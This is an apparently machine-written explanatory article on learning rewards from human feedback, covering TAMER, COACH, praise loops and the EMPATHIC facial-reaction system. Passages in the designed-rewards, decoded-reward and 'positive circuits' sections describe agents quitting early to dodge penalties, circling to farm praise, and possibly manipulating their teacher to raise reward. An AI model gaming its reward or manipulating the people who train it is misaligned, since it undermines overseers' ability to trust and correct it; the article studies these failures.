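# Learning reward functions from human feedback: how the source and noise of the reward shape what is learned

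## Rewards written by designers and rewards read from people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. A programmer usually writes the formula for the reward. When nobody can write a good formula, the reward can come from people instead, through the buttons they press, the ratings they give, the hearts they leave under a chatbot's message, their facial expressions or the electrical activity of their brains. Because such a reward is measured from a person, it can go wrong in ways that a formula can't.

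The running example is a robot arm that has to put aluminium cans in a recycling bin, taking them from a table that also holds other objects, while its owner watches from nearby. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a physical version of this task while studying whether a program could learn from onlookers' faces. Their scoring rule was +2 for a recycled can, −1 for any other object in the bin, and 0 the rest of the time.

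### The basic vocabulary

The *state* describes the situation at one moment: the position of the arm, the objects on the table, whatever the gripper holds. An *action* is a move open to the agent in that state, such as closing the gripper. The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, d_0, \gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action, and $d_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. ("Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, and not on the earlier history.)

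A *policy*, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing: for every state, it assigns a probability to each action. A run through the task is a trajectory, $\tau$, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count than earlier ones. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and the robot gets a reward of 2 for recycling a can at step 3 and a reward of $-1$ for dropping a plastic cup in the bin at step 5. The return, which is the sum of the discounted rewards, is $2(0.9^3) - 0.9^5$, or about 0.87. With the cup at step 3 and the can at step 5, the return is about 0.45. The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

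The +2/−1/0 rule is a *designed reward*: a programmer specifies it as a function of states and actions. The reward could instead come from the owner, through two buttons, one for approval and one for disapproval, or through a camera pointed at her face. Her view of what each outcome is worth may not match the rule. For example, she may dislike a cup in the bin far more than she likes a can there, because she has to fish the cup out.

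### Designed rewards fail too

Kaufmann and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that learned to quit early to avoid later negative rewards. The can rule has a milder version of this fault. If the robot's camera is poor and an object is a can with probability $p$, binning it earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one third. If the camera is so poor that $p$ is below one third for every object, the robot gets the most reward by standing still.

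Still, anyone can find this fault by looking at two numbers. The designer can change the −1 to −0.2, run the training again and see whether the robot moves. Reading the formula won't reveal every strange behaviour that might score well on it, and complicated designed rewards have often surprised their designers, but she can see in the code what is being maximised. She can't do this when a neural network turns video of a face into a reward, because no line of code specifies what the network rewards.

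The two kinds of reward are also more alike than they look. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) takes up the view that a reward written by a person is only evidence about the reward the person intended. In this account, the designer picks one formula from those she could have written, roughly because she expects it to produce good behaviour. Her +2 and −1 are then evidence about her wishes, as a button press is, and differ from it in how they reach the agent.

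### From the hidden reward to the decoded reward

The *hidden reward*, $R^H$, is the evaluation the owner actually holds, which the robot never observes. Her reaction, $x$, is what the sensors record: a button press, a second of video, a voltage at the scalp. The *decoded reward*, $r$, is the number the learning system computes from the reaction and trains on. In symbols:

$$x \sim P(x \mid \tau, R^H, c), \qquad r = D(x)$$

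In the first part, the reaction $x$ is a random draw whose probabilities depend on the robot's behaviour $\tau$, the hidden reward and the owner's condition $c$: how tired she is, what she expects and whether she is looking. In the second part, a decoder $D$ turns the reaction into a reward. Training increases the expected discounted sum of $D(x)$, but the owner wants it to increase the expected discounted sum of $R^H$. These goals match only to the extent that $D$ removes the effects that $P$ introduced.

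When feedback comes from a button, the decoder $D$ does almost nothing. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call the decoder a translation function. For *explicit feedback*, which people give on purpose to evaluate or teach, they set this function to the identity, so the measurement is already the reward. For *implicit feedback*, meaning reactions and behaviour that nobody intended as teaching, they require a statistical model to translate the measurement into a reward. A *reaction mapping* is a model of this kind, trained to estimate reward from recorded reactions.

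With a reaction mapping, the owner has to be present for as long as the robot is learning. Many systems avoid this with a *reward model*, which predicts the feedback a person would give to the robot's behaviour, and use its predictions in place of her feedback during training. Kaufmann and colleagues give three practical reasons for doing so: rating every action is a lot of work, the agent would have to wait for each rating, and people find it hard to assign numbers consistently. The reward model is a further estimate, learned from decoded rewards that may themselves be wrong.

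*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) considers an agent that must learn $D$ without ever seeing a true reward. The agent receives a "feedback vector" (any recorded signal) and must work out both what the signal means and how to act. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) points out that this is impossible without further assumptions, even if the signal contains the reward perfectly. For example, if the can robot's owner makes one face after cans and another after cups, the recordings don't show which face means "good", so a decoder with the signs reversed fits them just as well.

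The 2021 paper proves that learning can succeed under three assumptions. The signal must carry information about the reward. Given the reward, the signal must not depend on the situation or the action. Random actions must also earn little on average. The last assumption lets the robot tell high reward from low, because the face it sees most often while acting at random is probably the one that signals low reward. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024) describes the decoder in this setting as a function from the signal to a probability that the reward was 1. The second assumption seems easy to violate with human faces. An owner might smile at a can because she is pleased and grin at a toppled cup because it was funny. Her expression then depends on the event itself as well as on its value to her.

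### The problem as Cui and colleagues state it

Cui and colleagues give the general problem a name, learning from implicit human feedback, and a definition, the tuple

$$\langle S, A, T, R^H, X^H, \Xi, d_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$, $A$, $d_0$ and $\gamma$ are defined as before, and $T$ is the transition function. The hidden reward $R^H$ replaces the known reward. $X^H$ is the set of possible observations of the person, which are not synchronised with the robot's actions. The observation function $\Xi$ gives the probability of each observation $x$, given the trajectory of states and actions and the hidden reward. The agent must maximise the return under $R^H$ without ever observing $R^H$ itself.

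They compare this with the better-known partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the state. For example, a robot with a blurred camera can't tell a can from a cup, even though it has the right value for each. In learning from implicit human feedback, the unobserved variable is the person's reward function. The robot may see the can perfectly well but have no information about how much recycling it is worth to the person, and a better camera wouldn't help.

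The contrast between rewards written by designers and rewards read from people slightly simplifies the underlying definition. Cui and colleagues let the state include every human factor that influences the reaction, and a robot can't see most of those factors. In their fuller account, the hidden reward function stays constant over time, while the reactions change with the person's understanding of the task and of the agent's policy. The agent therefore has to separate at least two unknowns, what the person values and her state of mind, even though a single frown can reflect both.

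Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function $R^H$ may not exist where people judge by taste and judge inconsistently. It is safe enough to assume one for cans and cups, but for poems or conversation $R^H$ is better treated as a convenient fiction that serves as a baseline for measuring departures.

### Where the decoded reward departs from the hidden one

People react for reasons that have little to do with the task. Cui and colleagues list satisfaction, encouragement, amusement and frustration as possible meanings of one smile. Signals that look much simpler have the same problem. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Users often left a heart to end a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.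 The reward model trained on these hearts mostly captured positive tone and was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying active in the second week. A heart is therefore a much better sign that a user liked the chatbot than that the reply was right.

Even when a reaction concerns the task, measuring it adds errors. People react after a variable delay, and sometimes before an event they expect. The arm that Cui and colleagues used received 40 commands a second. At that rate, if an owner frowns one second after the robot grips a cup, the frown comes 40 actions late, and the system has to work out which action caused it. The owner may also be frowning at something unrelated, such as her phone. Button presses are delayed too, but there is no doubt about whether they happened.

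The same person can also react differently to the same outcome an hour later. Metz and colleagues say every measurement depends on the "human feedback state", which includes the person's knowledge and exhaustion. The owner beams when the first can is recycled. By the thirtieth, she expects success and barely looks up, although she values that can as much as the first. A decoder that receives only her facial expression will therefore output a lower value for recycling. Metz and colleagues suggest also recording some of the context and passing it to the decoder. This helps to the extent that the system can measure states such as boredom.

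Lastly, the formula for the reaction includes all of the robot's behaviour $\tau$, even the parts that have nothing to do with cans. A wave of the gripper that makes the owner laugh can raise the decoded reward, though it earns zero under the +2/−1/0 rule. Kaufmann and colleagues report, as a disputed point about learning from human feedback, that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its teacher. Such manipulation is an instance of *feedback influence*, in which the agent raises its decoded reward by changing the person, or what she sees, rather than by doing the task better.

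### Sources, from deliberate to involuntary

The severity of each of these problems depends on the source of the signal. Sources can be conveniently ordered from feedback that people give on purpose to responses they can't control.

| Source | In the can example | What the decoder must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons | The owner scores a run from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two | Very little: the answer is already a number or an order |
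| Emoji and clicks | She taps a heart in the robot's app, or starts another run | Whether the tap was about the sorting |
| Faces and voices | She frowns, nods or groans | What she reacted to, and whether she liked it |
| Micro-expressions and brain signals | She does nothing that she notices | Whether she reacted at all, and to what |

Ratings and comparisons are the main kinds of human feedback used to train language models. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers ask for them because nobody can write down a precise function for a good answer, but people can tell a better answer from a worse one more easily than they can produce a good one. Raters often mark the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale. In the early work with an eight-point scale that Lambert describes, the researchers reduced these ratings to "A beats B" before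 training the reward model. The winner is only the better of the answers shown, and both may be wrong. Deliberate feedback also has biases. Lambert lists a preference for long answers, agreement and flattery, and undue weight on an answer's opening words.

Emoji and clicks fall between explicit and implicit feedback. Tapping a heart is deliberate, yet Han and colleagues class it as an implicit signal, with some justification, since a user may tap it to say goodbye rather than to rate the message. These signals are free to collect but sparse, and only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predict whether a user of a deployed chatbot will leave a thumbs-up, continue the conversation or ask for a new reply, among other signals. Its developers kept only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions, which they used to select training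 examples, and said that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning was an open question.

Faces and voices can give deliberate feedback or show spontaneous reactions, depending on what the person believes she is doing. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recorded the facial expressions of 498 people while they trained an agent by pressing keys, and built a model that predicts the key press from the face. Each key press labels the expression that goes with it, which makes the model easier to train. But people who are teaching may not make the faces they would make as bystanders. Cui and colleagues told their participants only that the study was recording their reactions for research, to minimize deliberate signalling. With speech, a program can classify the words as positive, neutral or negative, or it can analyze the tone, which speakers control less.

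*Micro-expressions*, slight facial movements that last less than half a second, are at the involuntary end of the range. A camera running at 30 frames a second, the rate Cui and colleagues used, captures each one in at most fifteen frames, and training on acted, exaggerated expressions prepares a vision system badly for them. *Error-related potentials* are electrical brain responses, recorded at the scalp, that follow the perception of an error. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that they are attractive as a reward signal because they arise automatically, so the observer doesn't have to stop and say anything. The same paper reports that many earlier systems needed calibration for each user, or had to keep adjusting the decoder while in use, and treated the response as a simple yes or no. Politeness is unlikely to distort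 a signal that the observer doesn't produce on purpose, but her mistakes still can. If she takes a crushed can for a crisp packet, her brain may register an error when the robot gets it right.

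## What people mean when they praise or correct an agent

Even a button press, which needs almost no decoding, differs from a designed reward. The +2/−1/0 rule gives the can robot 0 for carrying a can towards the bin and +2 when the can drops in. The owner will probably press the approval button while the arm is still moving, because she can see where the movement leads. She is judging the action by its consequences. If the robot adds up her presses as it would a designed reward, it counts those consequences several times, and it can get as much reward for starting towards the bin as for dropping the can in.

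*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) describes two kinds of learner that a teacher might have in mind. A reward-maximising learner values praise itself and looks for the behaviour that brings the most of it over time. An action-feedback learner takes praise to mean that its last action was right. Both learners end up doing the same thing if the lesson is a single choice, but they can diverge when one action leads to another and the learner cares about future feedback.

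### TAMER: predicting the press

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced an algorithm called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The trainer watches the agent and presses one of two keys, which count as, say, +1 and −1. TAMER treats each press as a label on the agent's recent behaviour.

The first job is to work out which action the press was about. People need at least 0.2 seconds or so to react, and a fast agent has moved on by then. TAMER therefore uses a probability density $g$ over the trainer's reaction delay. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that it was the target:

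$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} g(x)\,dx$$

For one task, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If an arm received 40 commands a second, 16 commands would fall in that window, and each would get a sixteenth of the credit.

Next, TAMER fits a model of the press. In the simplest version the prediction is a weighted sum, $\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a list of numbers that describe the state and action. When a press $h$ arrives, the algorithm averages the descriptions of the recent actions according to their credit, $\bar\phi = \sum_i c_i \phi_i$, and moves the weights to reduce the error, with a step size $\alpha$:

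$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot\bar\phi)\,\bar\phi$$

Suppose the owner signals disapproval after the robot reaches for a cup and grips it. The two actions share the credit equally, each has its own weight, both weights start at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Both weights fall to −0.1. The model can learn different weights for them only after the owner responds to a reach without a grip, or a grip without a reach.

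Finally, the agent picks the action with the highest predicted press, without looking further ahead. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because the trainer has already considered the long-term effects. In reinforcement learning terms, the agent uses $\hat H$ as an *action value*, $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward-maximising agent would have to compute this value from many separate rewards. The trainer can also steer exploration. If she keeps punishing one action, its predicted press falls below that of another, and the agent tries the other action instead.

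Agents learn quickly this way. Nine people trained agents to play the computer game Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. One self-taught learner that Knox and Stone use for comparison cleared 5 lines in its third game and peaked at 50 after about 120 games. Programs that search directly over policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and made no progress in the first hundred. In a second task, nineteen people trained a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb out of a valley. The advantage over self-taught learners was smaller in this task. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

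### The same step, praised and then blamed

TAMER's model assigns one number to each action in each state. Knox and Stone suspected, but hadn't tested, that the true number changes because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that bears directly on this.

In one experiment, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Each participant was told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and was shown examples. For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third round every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. So all the participants saw the same first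 step in that round, and they rated it on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats). The average rating was 9.8 from participants whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

The ratings varied a lot within each group, and the 9.8 is only just distinguishable from zero. The evidence for a gap between the "bad" group and each of the others is much stronger. The participants had also heard about the dog's record, whereas the owner of a new robot has to observe its record herself. She can probably do this. When Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog over eight simulated days, the trainers' daily estimates of its ability closely matched its programmed ability, with an average correlation of 0.93.

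*Policy-dependent feedback* is feedback that varies in this way with what the agent currently tends to do. MacGlashan and colleagues model it with the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the agent's present policy, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi$ over the actions that the policy would choose. As an illustration, let the robot face a can and a cup and make one choice with no sequel:

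| Choice | Worth | Advantage if the robot nearly always bins the cup | Advantage if it nearly always bins the can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin the cup | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Leave both alone | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Bin the can | +2 | +3 | 0 |

An owner whose presses follow the advantage praises the robot for leaving both objects alone while it still habitually bins cups, but scolds it for the same inaction once it has learned to bin cans. Her praise for binning a can starts at +3 and falls to zero as the habit forms. MacGlashan and colleagues note that animal trainers deliberately use such strategies, which are useful because a trainer can always find something to praise in a beginner and can stop once the pupil performs well.

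Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), adapts a standard design in which one component of the program, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. In COACH the person replaces the critic. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy and $f_{t+1}$ for the press that follows action $a_t$, the update is

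$$\Delta\theta_t = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi(s_t,a_t)}\,f_{t+1}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi$ is the direction of parameter change that makes the action just taken more likely. Dividing it by the action's probability keeps common actions from dominating the updates just because they occur often. Praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its probability unchanged.

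If the presses equal the advantage on average, this rule converges to a policy that no small change can improve. The proof also allows the trainer to add any amount that depends only on the state. For example, adding half a point to every press in a given state makes learning noisier but doesn't change its average direction. The trainer must still judge each action against the robot's actual policy, which she can only estimate by watching.

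MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which made a decision every 33 milliseconds. Their program applied each press of the feedback button to the robot's action six decisions earlier and, with decreasing weight, to older actions. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts.

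The TAMER robot also forgot trained behavior, in one case because of praise. The researchers trained it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large reward, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. If its model had predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for driving, fitting the model to a single press worth 1 would lower the prediction for staying, and once that fell below 3, the robot would drive forward. In COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the robot more inclined to repeat the action.

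The trainer in this comparison was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports. The comparison therefore shows that a skilled trainer can exploit those strategies, but not how much an ordinary owner would gain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended the method to deep neural networks, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, reports success with agents that learn from raw pixels.

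### Guidance and silence

Thomaz and Breazeal, whose volunteers trained an agent in a simulated kitchen, found that people used rewards to direct the agent to its next action as well as to judge its last one. TAMER and COACH both apply feedback to earlier actions, so they would credit an encouraging "yes, that one" to whatever the agent had just done. One remedy is to give trainers a separate way to offer advice. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, the kitchen agent performed better when trainers could suggest actions as well as reward them.

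People give less feedback later in a session. The same paper reports that several TAMER studies found copious feedback early in training and very little afterwards. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could make the agent any better. MacGlashan and colleagues mention that dwindling feedback also caused difficulties for Isbell and colleagues' Cobot, a program in an online text-based world that learned from many users' "reward" and "punish" commands.

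Boredom would explain this, and so would policy-dependent feedback, since an advantage shrinks to zero as the agent improves. The eight-day dog experiment supports a mixture. Rewards for correct steps fell from the third day to the eighth, as they would if they tracked the advantage, but they stayed positive on the sixth and seventh days, when the dog made no mistakes and the advantage of a correct step would have been zero. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes another experiment, in which Knox and colleagues made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The trainers gave more feedback, so they can't simply have been tired, but the agents ended up performing worse.

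The decline in feedback matters because the decoder has to interpret silence. An ordinary reinforcement learner would record silence as zero reward, so a can that the robot recycles late in the session without comment would look less valuable than one it recycled earlier to praise. TAMER skips the update when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm estimates how often a particular trainer comments on right and wrong actions. If a trainer always scolds mistakes but rarely praises successes, the algorithm treats silence as evidence that the robot did well.

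### Praise and the endless loop

People who train agents are strongly biased towards praise. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) examined 46 people who had trained TAMER agents and found that 45 gave more positive than negative reward, while the other gave equal amounts. All eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game still gave more positive reward. In Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen task, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when agents generally perform worst, and 69.8% of all the feedback was positive.

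People tend to praise more than they blame, which doesn't fit the advantage as a model of their feedback. An action's advantage, averaged over the agent's own choices, is zero by definition, so feedback that followed it exactly would contain as much blame as praise, weighted by size. Trainers may be comparing the agent with an older and worse version of itself, or they may just be kind. COACH can tolerate some extra praise, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the action, but the same praise can badly mislead an agent that adds up its rewards.

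As an illustration, suppose the robot has picked up a can and is six steps from the bin. The owner praises every step of the way, at +0.5 each, and the episode ends when the can drops in. The robot can also carry the can round in a circle above the table. From where she sits this looks like an approach about half the time, so she praises half of the steps, and the robot's model predicts +0.25 for each. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two plans are worth

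$$0.5\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^5) \approx 2.93 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.25}{1-0.99} = 25$$

The robot circles forever. To make delivery worth more than circling, the owner would have to add a bonus of over 23 at the bin, or about 46 ordinary presses. Blaming the circling steps as often as she praises them would also work, since the loop would be worth nothing, but she would have to notice what the robot is doing and why. With a discount factor of 0, the robot compares only the next step, +0.5 against +0.25, and heads for the bin. The two plans are equally good when the discount factor is about 0.89.

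Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem, which they first described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the problem without identifying it. They used discount factors of 0.7 to 0.9 in most work with human reward, whereas factors below 0.9 are rare with designed rewards.

To see how common the circuits are, Knox and Stone gave an agent that looked ahead the reward models that TAMER had learned from nineteen trainers of the simulated car. With a discount factor of 1, all nineteen models led to the worst possible performance. With 0.99, eighteen did. Overall, the agents collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. However, these trainers had been responding to a short-sighted agent, and might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead.

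To address that objection, a second experiment used the same discount factor for training and testing. People on Mechanical Turk trained a simulated robot to cross a small maze, and success still fell as the discount factor rose. Of the trainers' 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. The trainers did adapt somewhat. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one person in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the trainers who mostly punished still left at least one positive loop.

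### Praise as a message

The loops make sense if trainers intend their feedback as messages. Ho and colleagues tested this by asking 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Each dog made a single move, and the participants responded on a scale coded from −1 to +1. The researchers added up each person's feedback around a six-step loop that went along the path, through the garden and back to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and averaged +1.20.

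Almost all the participants (92%) also said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. They evidently understood the appeal of this sequence, yet they gave very similar feedback while trying to teach the dog to go indoors. In the eight-day experiment, where the trainers could watch one dog improve, the loop had a positive total for 24 of 37 people, and the average total fell to +0.67.

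People who use rewards as messages don't always mean "that action was correct". When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people by their feedback, 17 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Only one person in the whole experiment gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog. The second pattern creates an even easier loop, since the dog can collect praise by pacing up and down the path. It would also confuse a learner that treated each reward as a judgement of the action, because moves in both directions would count as correct. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were teaching one part of the lesson first, or expected the dog to understand that all path squares are alike.

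In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, added experiments in which people taught live learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward and some of which interpreted it as a signal. If people understood that the first kind exploits loops, they ought to withdraw the praise that feeds them. Across all their experiments, the researchers found a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as signals. The learner they propose treats the teacher's intended behaviour, $\pi^*$, as unknown and applies Bayes' rule:

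$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

The learner starts with a prior belief about what the teacher might want. It then raises the probability of each candidate behaviour according to how likely a teacher with that aim would be to give the feedback $f_i$ in the history $h_t$. Praise will not lead this learner to favour circling unless a teacher might plausibly be teaching it to circle. What it learns depends on $P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$, the assumption about how teachers respond. The simplest version of that assumption would not hold for the 17 people who praised the dog for walking the wrong way along the path.

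People seem to interpret punishment in a similar way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to be as effective as one that hurts.

### What short-sighted learning costs

An agent with a discount factor of 0 avoids the loops, but it learns only which steps its owner likes, not where they lead. She has to comment on each kind of move in each part of the workspace, and if somebody puts a box in the way, her praise for the old route doesn't help the robot find a new one. A far-sighted agent could in principle learn the task from a single reward for a can in the bin, and it might discover a better route than any she had thought of.

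Knox and Stone recovered some of this by changing what happens at the goal. In the maze experiment, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could earn no more praise. They ran the experiment again as a *continuing task*, in which an agent that reached the goal went straight back to the start and kept earning praise. In the can example, if a new can appears as soon as the last one is in the bin and the owner keeps up her praise, delivering cans is worth $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$, twice as much as circling. More generally, adding the same amount to every reward in a continuing task doesn't change which policy is best, so a uniform surplus of praise does no harm.

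In the continuing maze, agents with every discount factor below 1 learned about equally well, and those with 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone also placed the successfully trained agents in ten squares off the best path. Of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten squares, so they had learned more than a single route. When an obstacle blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 found a way round it, but no agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did. Some of the difference in the off-path test may reflect how often agents with different discount factors visited those squares during training.

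The maze had only 30 squares, and the program recalculated the value of each one about 40 times between steps. No robot could do this for every position of an arm and every arrangement of objects on a table. Practical learning algorithms concentrate on states close to the current one, and when Knox and Stone used such an algorithm in the continuing maze, the median number of steps to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that praise was again the cause. The agent's estimates all start at zero, and praise raises the ones near where it has been, so familiar squares look better than any it hasn't tried. The agent stays among them, and the trainer never gets the chance to praise it for going further. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learning for the applications of the time, and left far-sighted learning from human reward in complex tasks as a research problem.

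## Learning from smiles, frowns and nods

Spontaneous facial expressions take no effort, and people keep making them after they have stopped giving deliberate feedback. An owner who is tired of pressing buttons, for example, may still wince when her robot drops a cup in the recycling bin. But before a robot can learn from these expressions, someone has to find out which ones correspond to which rewards.

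Cui and colleagues' system, EMPATHIC, gets this information from people with a financial stake in the outcome. In the first stage, observers watch an agent whose rewards the researchers know, and a neural network learns to predict those rewards from the observers' faces and head movements. In the second stage, the trained network serves as the reaction mapping for an agent that can't observe any rewards.

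### Paying people to care

The training task was a computer game called Robotaxi, in which a bus drives around a grid of 64 squares. The bus earned $6 for picking up a passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, each watched three sessions. They started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a bus for each session, and won or lost chips according to the bus's score. At the end, they exchanged their chips for a gift card.

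Cui and colleagues added several details to strengthen the reactions. Observers chose their own bus, though this affected only its appearance. The bus headed for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random, and at every step it had a one-in-ten chance of picking again, so it sometimes changed course for no apparent reason. Observers also drove the bus beforehand, so that their faces wouldn't show them working out the rules.

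### From a face to a belief about rewards

In each video frame, a program called OpenFace measures the position of the head and the activity of *facial action units*, which are movements of individual facial muscles or small groups of them, such as raising the inner eyebrow. EMPATHIC subtracts a running average from the head position to remove the effect of where the person is sitting. It then calculates how fast the head is moving back and forth to detect nods and shakes. Finally, it merges runs of consecutive frames, keeping the highest value of each measurement.

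The network receives 13 of these merged frames and outputs probabilities for the three rewards, −5, −1 and +6. Training reduces a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,y\cdot\log p \;-\; \lambda_1\, y_{bin}\cdot\log p_{bin} \;+\; \lambda_2\,\lVert a - o\rVert$$

Here $y$ marks the correct reward and $p$ is the network's list of probabilities, so the first part is large when the network gives the correct reward a low probability. The second part does the same for the sign alone, treating −1 and −5 as one class. The third part compares the network's outputs $o$ with labels $a$, which two of the researchers made by watching the videos, without seeing the game, and marking every smile, pout, frown, nod, head shake, eye-roll and raised eyebrow. In the best version of the system, the part for the sign had twice the weight of the others.

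These labels also helped Cui and colleagues choose the time window for matching reactions to events. Reactions tended to start between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Of the windows they tried within this range, the one that worked best began at the event. The system therefore has to wait before it can judge an event, and it ignores any expression the observer made beforehand, such as when she saw a crash coming.

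The network learned only from moments when the bus had hit or picked up something, so it had to decide only which of three rewards a person had just seen. That is easier than also deciding whether the person had seen anything worth reacting to. Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other quantities from the faces, including the advantage, which had seemed a promising model of deliberate feedback. None of these models did better than always guessing the average. They suspect this is because the video hardly changes from one time step to the next, while the correct answer often does.

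In the second stage, the agent knows the three possible rewards and the three types of object, but not which belongs to which. There are six ways to match them. After each event, the agent updates its belief in each matching, $m$, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

Here $q$ is the event and $x$ is the observer's reaction. Suppose the bus hits a red block, and the network estimates from the observer's face that the reward was +6 with probability 0.5, −1 with probability 0.3 and −5 with probability 0.2. The agent's belief that red blocks are worth +6 rises from one third to 0.5. If a second red block produces the same reading, the belief rises to $0.25/(0.25+0.09+0.04)$, or about 0.66. Many weak readings can add up to a confident belief if their errors are independent. If the observer smiled both times because she found the bus funny, both readings contain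 the same error, but the agent treats them as independent evidence.

### How well it worked

Before they trained the network, six of the researchers tried its task themselves. Each watched one session from every observer, with coloured blocks in place of the passengers, roadblocks and cars, and ranked the colours by reward. Their scores are Kendall rank correlations (τ), calculated as the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guesses average 0. A ranking that swaps only the roadblock and the parked car scores 1/3.

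The six readers averaged 0.209, and one scored below zero. The best scored 0.569 and was the only one clearly better than chance after correcting for the six tests. So the faces contained the information, but most of the readers could barely extract it, even though they knew the game very well.

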